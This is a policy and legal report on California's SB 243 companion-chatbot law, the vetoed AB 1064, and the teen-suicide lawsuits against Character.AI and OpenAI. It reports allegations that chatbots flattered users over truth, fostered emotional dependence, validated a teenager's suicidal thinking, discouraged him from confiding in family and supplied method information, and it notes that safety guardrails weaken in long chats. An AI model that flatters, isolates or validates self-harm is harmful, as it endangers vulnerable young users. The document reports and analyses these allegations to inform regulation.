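# California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and the vetoed AB 1064

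## The deaths and lawsuits behind the two bills

SB 243 is a California law that sets safety rules for companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers shaped the debate on both bills. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In California, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of their son Adam. In 2026, legislators named a second chatbot law, Adam's Law, after him.

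### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A companion chatbot gives human-like replies, can meet some of a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Character.AI is the best-known companion chatbot service. Its users chat with many "Characters", most of them made by other users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The service runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes by predicting one fragment at a time.

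Such a model does not retain anything about a user between conversations, so developers add a memory. The service stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them to the model with the user's new message, so the reply can mention last week's exam or a quarrel at home. Developers can also add a persona, a written description of a character's name, temperament and manner of speaking that accompanies every exchange and keeps the replies consistent. To the user, the chatbot seems like the same acquaintance each time. Persistent memory, mannerisms that convey empathy and round-the-clock availability are ordinary selling points, but in the petition behind San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for people suing OpenAI list them among the design choices that they say foster dependence and crowd out human relationships.

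The same lawyers also allege sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of their interests. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later chatbot bill, traces sycophancy to how models are trained. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it with feedback from people, which can end up rewarding answers that confirm the user's own account over accurate ones. The analysis cites experiments by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often on average than human respondents did. A single exchange with a sycophantic system left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted such systems more and wanted to use them again, which gives a company that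 depends on engagement a reason not to fix the flaw. But the experiments concerned quarrels and misdeeds and included no teenagers in crisis, so the claim that flattery leads to self-harm still rests on inference and on families' allegations.

The same can happen with a chatbot that isn't sold for companionship. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but it also has a memory and a conversational manner, and a teenager who starts using it for homework can come to use it for company. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, gives such an account in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He says Mathias began using it in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and that the family saw no cause for worry.

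Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots as companions depend heavily on how the question is worded. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. It surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It described AI companions to them as something like digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time, and told them to exclude homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. Both a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night and one who once tried a joke character could answer yes under that definition. About a third of the sample had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

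In September and October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, asking instead about named products and particular uses. It found that 64% used chatbots, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. It also found that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's figure for teenagers who had tried a "companion" was higher than Pew's for those who used any chatbot, partly because Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever tried one and respondents probably read its description broadly. Common Sense Media also sponsored AB 1064, so the higher figure came from a participant in the debate. Pew's 12% is the closer measure of the behaviour at issue in the lawsuits.

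### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. His mother sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. She alleged that his extensive and deeply intimate exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, including one that played a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*, led to his death. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the service, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Google was included because of its history with the founders, who had both worked there before starting Character.AI in 2021. They returned in 2024 with dozens of colleagues under a deal that, according to Harrison Dupré, brought Character.AI $2.7 billion.

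Garcia's main claim was product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. She also sued for wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred every claim and that an app is not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding a wrong. These arguments appear in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the app maker Veisund's digest of the court dockets.

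In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She dismissed the emotional-distress claim and the claims against Alphabet, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Garcia could bring product liability claims over alleged defects in the app's design, such as a lack of age verification and reporting tools, but not over the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot's persona is both a design choice and a stream of words. The ruling settled no facts, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were.

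No court will now decide whether Garcia's allegations are true. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. The terms are not in the docket. According to Moen, three other family suits against the company were settled and dismissed the same month. They included a suit that two Texas parents filed in December 2024 on behalf of their children, and a Colorado suit that Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta filed in September 2025 over their 13-year-old daughter. A settlement is not an admission, so Character.AI's responsibility for Setzer's death remains an allegation.

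Character.AI changed its service while the suits were pending. Around the time Garcia sued, it introduced a pop-up that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis hotline, and it later built a more restrictive version of its model for minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company can identify minors, so it also announced new "age assurance", its term for methods of establishing or estimating a user's age.

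Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if no buyer came forward to keep it running. The Walt Disney Company agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), but that deal alone would not keep the chatbots online. The bankruptcy court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, the company announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

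### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the suit alleges that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, cultivated a psychological dependence in Adam, validated his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

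The Raines sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Such an allegation can strengthen a design defect claim because it points to a safer design that the maker could have used.

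OpenAI first responded in a blog post on the day of the suit, promising to refine how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is the closest OpenAI has come to an admission in the case, but it did not concede that the weakness played a part in Adam's death. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. It had released that update about two weeks after Adam died, so the update could not have contributed to his death.

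In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product, since its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. It also wrote that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point only partly rebuts the parents' account, because a chatbot can refer a user to help and still carry on the conversation after each referral, and the Raines' complaint is largely about what the conversation contained.

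No court has decided between these accounts. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT so that they could be managed together, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. Murphy also paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The central dispute, as The San Francisco Focal describes it, resembles the one in Florida. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a defectively designed product. If OpenAI prevails on that point, the families lose their strict liability claims, which require proof that a defect caused harm but not that the company was careless. They could still sue for negligence, but would then have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

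OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. If a teenager agrees to link accounts, a parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off memory or voice mode. OpenAI also alerts the parent if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. In January 2026, the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those it judged to be under 18, including teenagers whose parents have not set up controls.

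### The wider litigation and the 2025 calendar

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The Habib family's suit was one of three that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those suits to the states' recently settled claims against Meta. As of 25 October 2026, by Moen's count, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

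California's legislators therefore acted on allegations, and for most of the session the only allegations were against Character.AI. Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February, while Adam Raine was still alive. His parents' suit became public only in the last weeks of the session. The Legislature passed both bills in September 2025, and Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October. OpenAI had introduced its parental controls about two weeks earlier, and Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about two weeks later. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026.

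## What SB 243 requires, and whom it covers

SB 243 added six sections, 22601 to 22606, to California's Business and Professions Code. It imposes duties on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Some duties protect every user, while others protect only users the operator knows are minors.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its abilities. The chatbot must give human-like replies and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship. A company therefore can't avoid the definition by marketing its product for something else. AB 1064 had a narrower definition.

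The Legislature did not define "social needs". TechNet, a technology trade association, asked whether a chatbot that conducts practice job interviews would meet a social need. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) responded by citing the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are needs for belonging that people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. A practice interview would not normally be that kind of relationship. A court could consult the committee's answer but need not follow it.

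It is also unclear whether a companion chatbot must have a memory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that SB 243's definition is slightly broader than that of New York's companion chatbot law, enacted earlier in 2025, because it does not refer to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) takes SB 243's definition to cover only systems that can recall past interactions. This is the more natural reading, since a chatbot that starts afresh each time can hardly sustain a relationship. But the word "including" could be read to mean that memory is only one way of meeting a social need.

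Romance apps clearly fall within the definition. Replika, for example, lets paying users choose "partner" or "spouse" as the relationship type. ChatGPT probably falls within it too, and Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. TechNet argued that general-purpose models should be excluded because users are less likely to mistake them for people. The committee replied that the danger was emotional dependence, and cited a New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after prompting it to act as her boyfriend.

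SB 243 excludes three kinds of product, each under certain conditions. One exclusion covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT doesn't qualify, because people also use it for companionship. A shop's customer service bot might stop qualifying if the shop gave it a personality and let it chat about customers' lives, but SB 243 would apply only if the bot also met the main definition of a companion chatbot.

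A video game character is exempt if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. For example, an innkeeper who talks about quests is not exempt if it can also comfort a player after a bad day at school. The word "cannot" sets a demanding standard for characters that run on large language models, because developers often restrict them with written instructions that players can sometimes get around.

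A smart speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A device that only sets timers and plays music is exempt, but one that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them may not be. In *SB 243*, a letter from the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, Haworth (2025) complained that this exemption left out products such as Amazon's Alexa. The complaint is fair for simple voice assistants but weaker for conversational ones.

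### Duties towards every user

An operator must give a clear notice that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. On an app that openly advertises AI characters, an operator could argue that no reasonable person would make that mistake, so it owes no notice. Levi, McTigue and Slawe, in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, note that the law does not explain how to apply the test, and advise companies to give the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits. New York's simpler law requires a notice to all users at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

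The duty on suicide and self-harm is stricter. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service, but operators largely decide what else goes into it. The Legislature also did not specify how well the protocol has to work. Megan Garcia therefore overstated the law's effect when she welcomed SB 243 as a guarantee that companion chatbots could no longer talk to children about suicide (Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*).

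In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence was that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help. Doing so would meet only part of this duty, because the protocol must also aim to keep the chatbot from producing harmful content.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed this duty as too vague, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). It also argued that the duty regulates speech by its content, so the state would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. It conceded that preventing suicide is probably such an interest, but said that operators could not tell which protocols would satisfy the law. The foundation was addressing an earlier draft, but the open-ended wording it criticised is still in the law.

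The Future of Privacy Forum warns that safety protocols may require operators to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health in order to detect a crisis. It also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These self-reports do not show that the chatbot helped, but they are a reason to worry about a protocol that makes it drop the subject as soon as a user raises it.

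Operators must also warn all users, however they access the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This requirement does not oblige operators to exclude minors.

### Users the operator knows are minors

An operator has three further duties toward a user it knows is a minor. It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, even if that is obvious. During a continuing interaction, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

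The Legislature did not define "knows", and SB 243 does not require operators to ask users their age or check the answers. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date, or uses a service that never asks for one, may therefore get none of the three protections. It is less clear whether an operator "knows" a user is a minor when the user mentions being in eighth grade, or when an age-estimation system like OpenAI's estimates that the account probably belongs to a minor. Haworth read the wording as requiring "actual knowledge", a standard she said operators can easily ignore. On that reading, an estimate might not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that what an operator "knows" will depend partly on what information it collects, which gives operators a reason to learn less about their users. Adam's Law repeals these three duties and takes a different approach to age.

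The rule on sexual content covers only images and direct urging, so a chatbot that narrates a sexual scene with a child in words may not break it. Padilla tried to close this gap in 2026 with SB 300. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would drop the phrase "institute reasonable measures", extend the rule beyond visual material, and specify that the duties to minors depend on actual knowledge. Industry groups called the bill premature and objected to how it would interact with the right to sue under SB 243. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows that the bill had passed the Senate and reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee by July 2026.

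### Whether reminders change behaviour

Legislators had a plausible reason to require reminders that a chatbot is artificial and prompts to take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum says these notices are meant to prevent deception and curb excessive use, and the California State Association of Psychiatrists singled them out when it endorsed the bill. Neither group cites a test of whether they work. The Assembly committee's analysis cites research on sycophancy, loneliness and emotional attachment, but no experiment on whether such notices change what people do.

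The indirect evidence in that analysis is mixed. It describes a Belgian man who reportedly came to believe that a chatbot was a real person, and a reminder might help someone in that position. But it also cites research in which people formed emotional connections with bots as basic as those that take coffee orders. The woman who fell in love with ChatGPT had set up the role-play herself, so she already knew she was talking to an AI. If the main danger is dependence, as the committee argued, a notice that only corrects a mistaken belief is a weak remedy. A prompt to take a break might do more, since it can interrupt a long session even when the user knows the chatbot isn't human.

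Many minors would never see the three-hour reminder. Average use of Character.AI is around two hours a day, according to the committee's analysis. SB 243 also does not define when an interaction stops "continuing". If closing the app restarts the count, a teenager could chat for two and a half hours both before and after dinner without a reminder. Operators could compare session lengths with and without reminders, but SB 243 does not require it.

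### The yearly reports

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention in California's Department of Public Health. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The office must publish data from the reports, which may not contain personal information about users.

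The number of referrals an operator reports depends on both how much distress users express and how well the operator detects it. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once during the year, and each platform sends a referral whenever it detects such a message. If one detects 90% of the messages, it reports 900 referrals. If the other detects 30%, it reports 300 and fails to refer 700 people, yet its lower number could make it look safer.

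False alarms can distort the count further. If the better platform has another million users and mistakenly sends a referral to one in every thousand of them, it adds 1,000 referrals to its 900, and more than half of its 1,900 referrals are mistakes. The count also includes every notice a user receives, so one person who receives 100 notices adds 100 to it.

Operators do not have to report how many users they have, how many referrals went to minors or what happened after a referral. The figures might still show that a large platform makes almost no referrals, or that a company's figures changed suddenly while its methods stayed the same. They cannot show the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, which Padilla's office said the reports would cover.

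SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Operators' figures would be easier to compare if they all used the same methods, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not specify what qualifies as evidence-based or which remarks count as suicidal ideation. The Department of Public Health told legislators that its existing staff could collect and publish the data, which suggests a modest role for its Office of Suicide Prevention.

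### Suing an operator

SB 243 creates a private right of action, which lets a person sue an operator if a violation caused them "injury in fact", a legal term for a real and particular harm. A court can order the operator to comply and award legal fees, along with the person's actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not assign enforcement to a state agency.

The Legislature did not define what counts as one violation, which can affect how much a user recovers. For example, a 15-year-old might chat for ten hours without stopping on a service that knows her age but fails to send the reminders due after three, six and nine hours. She would first have to prove that the missing reminders harmed her, which may be difficult. With $500 in proven losses, she would receive $3,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, or $1,000 if the whole session counts as one.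 For 10,000 teenagers in her position, the total would be $30 million or $10 million. The definition would not affect someone with losses of $20,000, who could recover the full amount either way.

TechNet argued that private suits would punish trivial failures, such as a glitch that delays one reminder, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. The injury requirement partly answers this objection, because a glitch that harms nobody gives no grounds to sue. For people with small losses, recovering legal fees may matter more than the $1,000, which would not pay for a lawsuit. SB 243 also leaves an operator's other legal duties in place, so a company that complies with it can still face product liability and negligence claims like those of the Garcia and Raine families.

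A California mother invoked SB 243 when she sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, which makes the companion app PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles in early December 2026, according to *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026). She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, that the girl indicated early in a chat that she was under 13, and that a chatbot posing as a classmate described sexual acts with her. Neither company had commented by 4 December.

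The case could test several of SB 243's uncertain terms. A court may have to decide whether an operator "knows" what a child has typed into a chat, and whether sexual descriptions in text count as direct urging. If the SB 243 claim extends to Google, the court may also have to decide whether distributing an app through a store makes the platform "available". The mother says her daughter needs continuing therapy, and its cost could count towards actual damages.

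### How the bill narrowed

SB 243 began as a broader attempt to limit how chatbots hold people's attention. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed it that February, partly because it restricted engagement tactics that harm minors. Early versions would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The reward might be an unprompted "I miss you" to someone who has stopped replying. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised this provision in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), arguing that such techniques lead to compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the state had not shown a problem serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience.

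The final law omits the provision. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, describes amendments of 4 September 2025 that cut back the notices, replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted some products. The table compares the version the Assembly committee considered in July with the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Final law |
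|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For all users, at the start and every three hours | Where a reasonable person would mistake it for a human; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours |
| Unpredictable rewards | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Suicide protocol | Responds to thoughts that users express | Also aims to prevent harmful content from the chatbot |
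| Sexual content | No rule | Limits for known minors |
| Yearly report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | Number of crisis referrals, with a description of protocols |
| Outside audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Exclusions | Customer service bots | Customer service and some other work bots, some game characters and some voice assistants |

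Some of the final wording is stronger than the July version, notably on sexual content and on what the chatbot itself produces. But the yearly report no longer has to include how often a chatbot brought up suicide, the figure closest to the families' allegations. Without audits, outsiders are also less likely to find out whether a published protocol works.

Haworth withdrew Tech Oversight California's support on 7 September, warning that the amended bill would give parents a false sense of protection. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media, the California pediatricians and the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction also dropped their support. Some industry groups became more favourable to the bill. The head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, called SB 243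 "practical, targeted, and workable". A policy manager at the Computer & Communications Industry Association found it more reasonable than AB 1064, but the Senate still listed the association as an opponent on 10 September. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, asked Newsom to veto both bills.

Two people briefed on the amendments told Lima-Strong that the drafters had consulted the governor's office. Padilla defended the compromise, arguing that a bill protects nobody until a governor signs it. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 33 to 3. Common Sense Media turned its efforts to AB 1064, which its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called "the bill that matters".

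## AB 1064 and the dispute over whether it was a ban

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful behaviour. Supporters saw this as a basic safety requirement. The technology industry, and eventually Newsom, thought it could prevent minors from using AI chatbots at all.

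### From a standards board to a chatbot bill

Bauer-Kahan introduced a much larger scheme on 20 February 2025. It would have created a standards board within the Government Operations Agency to assess and regulate the AI that children use, according to Contra Costa News' *Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025). Three legislative analyses from 2025, all titled *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, show how the bill shrank.

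Under the April version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, the board would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep minors away from products in the top level. That level included most systems that collect children's biometric data, such as faceprints and voice recordings, and systems that give children a "social score", a rating of their behaviour or character that is likely to harm them. It also included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment. Software that assessed pupils or targeted advertisements at children would have stayed on the market, but its developers would have had to study its effects before and after release.

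By late May the board had been removed from the bill, a change supporters attributed to the state's budget problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee records that the bill still banned social scoring and most collection of biometric data when the Assembly passed it on 2 June. The deepest cuts came on 5 September, when, according to the Senate Rules Committee, amendments limited the bill to companion chatbots and removed its restrictions on training AI with children's data and its protections for whistleblowers. The final list of harmful behaviours was longer than April's but dropped emotional attachment, although the Raines allege that ChatGPT cultivated a dependence in their son.

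### What the final text required

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text the Legislature sent to Newsom. The bill defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system had to do all three to meet the definition. SB 243's definition does not require emotional questions. AB 1064 exempted customer service bots, internal business tools and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

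An operator could not make a companion chatbot available to a child if it was foreseeably capable of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
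- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five.

Until 2027, the rule would have applied only to users the operator actually knew were children. From 1 January 2027, an operator would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. That would have closed SB 243's gap on users of unknown age but also required some form of age assurance for adults.

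Under AB 1064, the attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. SB 243 has no state penalty and does not mention punitive damages.

### Why "capable" was a demanding test

If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every million conversations, it would do so about 100 times in 100 million conversations with minors. Making it ten times safer would still leave about ten failures, and the chatbot would still be capable of the behaviour. Developers can make a bad reply from a large language model rarer, but they cannot prove that it will never occur. Ordinary testing would not reliably reveal such a rare fault either. Even at the original rate, the chatbot would have roughly a 90% chance of completing 100,000 test conversations without encouraging self-harm.

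Much would have depended on the word "foreseeably", which the bill did not define. A court might have limited its meaning to behaviour that a sensible operator would expect in ordinary use, and so excused rare failures. But an operator that discovers a one-in-a-million failure in its own tests has foreseen it, so careful testing could have weakened its legal position. A plaintiff could also have cited the bill's finding that safeguards become less effective in long conversations, and argued that failures were foreseeable in any chatbot that allowed long chats.

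A duty to take reasonable measures, like SB 243's rule on sexual content, would treat the same chatbot differently. A court would ask how the operator tested the chatbot, what filters it used and how it responded to reports of harm. An operator with sound precautions could comply even after 100 failures, but ignoring a known defect could put it in violation after only ten. This standard is fairer to careful companies but harder on families, who would have to show which precautions were reasonable when the company holds most of the evidence.

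### The argument for the veto

The Senate passed the final bill by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8. *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (Tosney, 2025), the Assembly's last analysis of the bill, reprints Newsom's message, in which he wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He did not explain how, but a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had already argued that operators would exclude minors because the bill covered general-purpose chatbots and no operator could rule out every listed behaviour. Newsom added that exclusion would leave young people unprepared for a world full of AI.

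The claim about general-purpose chatbots is largely right. Tosney wrote that the definition included those that simulate sustained relationships, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. The association (CCIA, 2025) went further in its letter asking for a veto, arguing that the definition might cover effectively all chatbots. Most chatbots retain some context and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them, and the bill did not define an "emotion-based" question. The association's example of a bot that asks whether a user needs anything is far-fetched, but a journaling app that prompts teenagers to write about their feelings is a harder case. The association also objected to wording that was no longer in the bill, including a test of whether a product was "intended to be used" by a child.

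Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted chatbots' most harmful characteristics, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools (Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025)). Common Sense Media and its allies did not deny that the definition could cover general-purpose products, but argued that such products regularly include companion features, which increase the risk that young users become attached. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would have excluded the product at the centre of the Raine case from the bill.

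Supporters had a weaker answer to the claim that operators could not comply. Bauer-Kahan said the bill required chatbots to be "safe by design", so that "they do not do the most harmful things" (Lima-Strong). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) called the bill's terms fundamental safety requirements. Neither explained how an operator could show that a language model was incapable of something it might do once in a million conversations. The industry coalition pointed out that ordinary weight-loss tips could encourage disordered eating in a user whose illness the chatbot had no information about.

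The penalties would have given operators a reason to exclude minors, especially as the bill did not define what counted as a single violation. If each of the 100 failures in the earlier example counted as one, the state could have sought $2.5 million. If giving each child access to an unsafe chatbot were a separate violation, an operator with a million young users would have faced up to $25 billion. Two weeks after the veto, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for minors, which shows that a company may exclude them even without such a law. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its teenage users and added parental controls.

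But a chatbot had to have all three features to meet the definition, so a company could have switched off memory between conversations for minors, as OpenAI already let parents do, and argued that the rest of the bill no longer applied. CCIA itself acknowledged that a chatbot configured to retain no context might fall outside the definition. Minors would therefore probably have lost personalisation, including tutors that remember what a pupil struggled with last week. That would have been a real loss, and the coalition named customised tutors among the products at risk, but it would have fallen well short of a total ban.

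Newsom's concern about education depends on how much access minors would have lost. He argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely and to recognise bias and misinformation in its answers, and that the state could not prepare them by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". Bauer-Kahan's answer about educational tools also applies to this argument, since learning how AI works does not require a chatbot that simulates friendship. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who supported the bill, was more worried about companies treating children as "test subjects". Newsom's objection would have been serious, though, if operators had withdrawn general-purpose chatbots entirely, because well over half of the teenagers in Pew's survey used ChatGPT.

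### Validation and factual accuracy

The industry objected particularly to the clause on validation. Aodhan Downey, a policy manager at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told Lima-Strong it was one of several "subjective" standards that could expose companies to a wave of lawsuits. Other critics told Axios the clause would force companies and regulators to decide what is true. The coalition asked how a chatbot should respond to a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa Claus is real, or to a child who asks whether a sick parent will die.

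The clause did not require every answer to be accurate, since a chatbot that gets a date wrong has not put the user's beliefs ahead of the facts. A chatbot could also answer the child with a sick parent gently without saying anything false. The Santa Claus example is a better objection, because playing along does put a child's belief ahead of the truth. Tosney's summary calls the behaviour "excessive sycophancy", which suggests that harmless tact was not the target, but the bill does not use the word "excessive".

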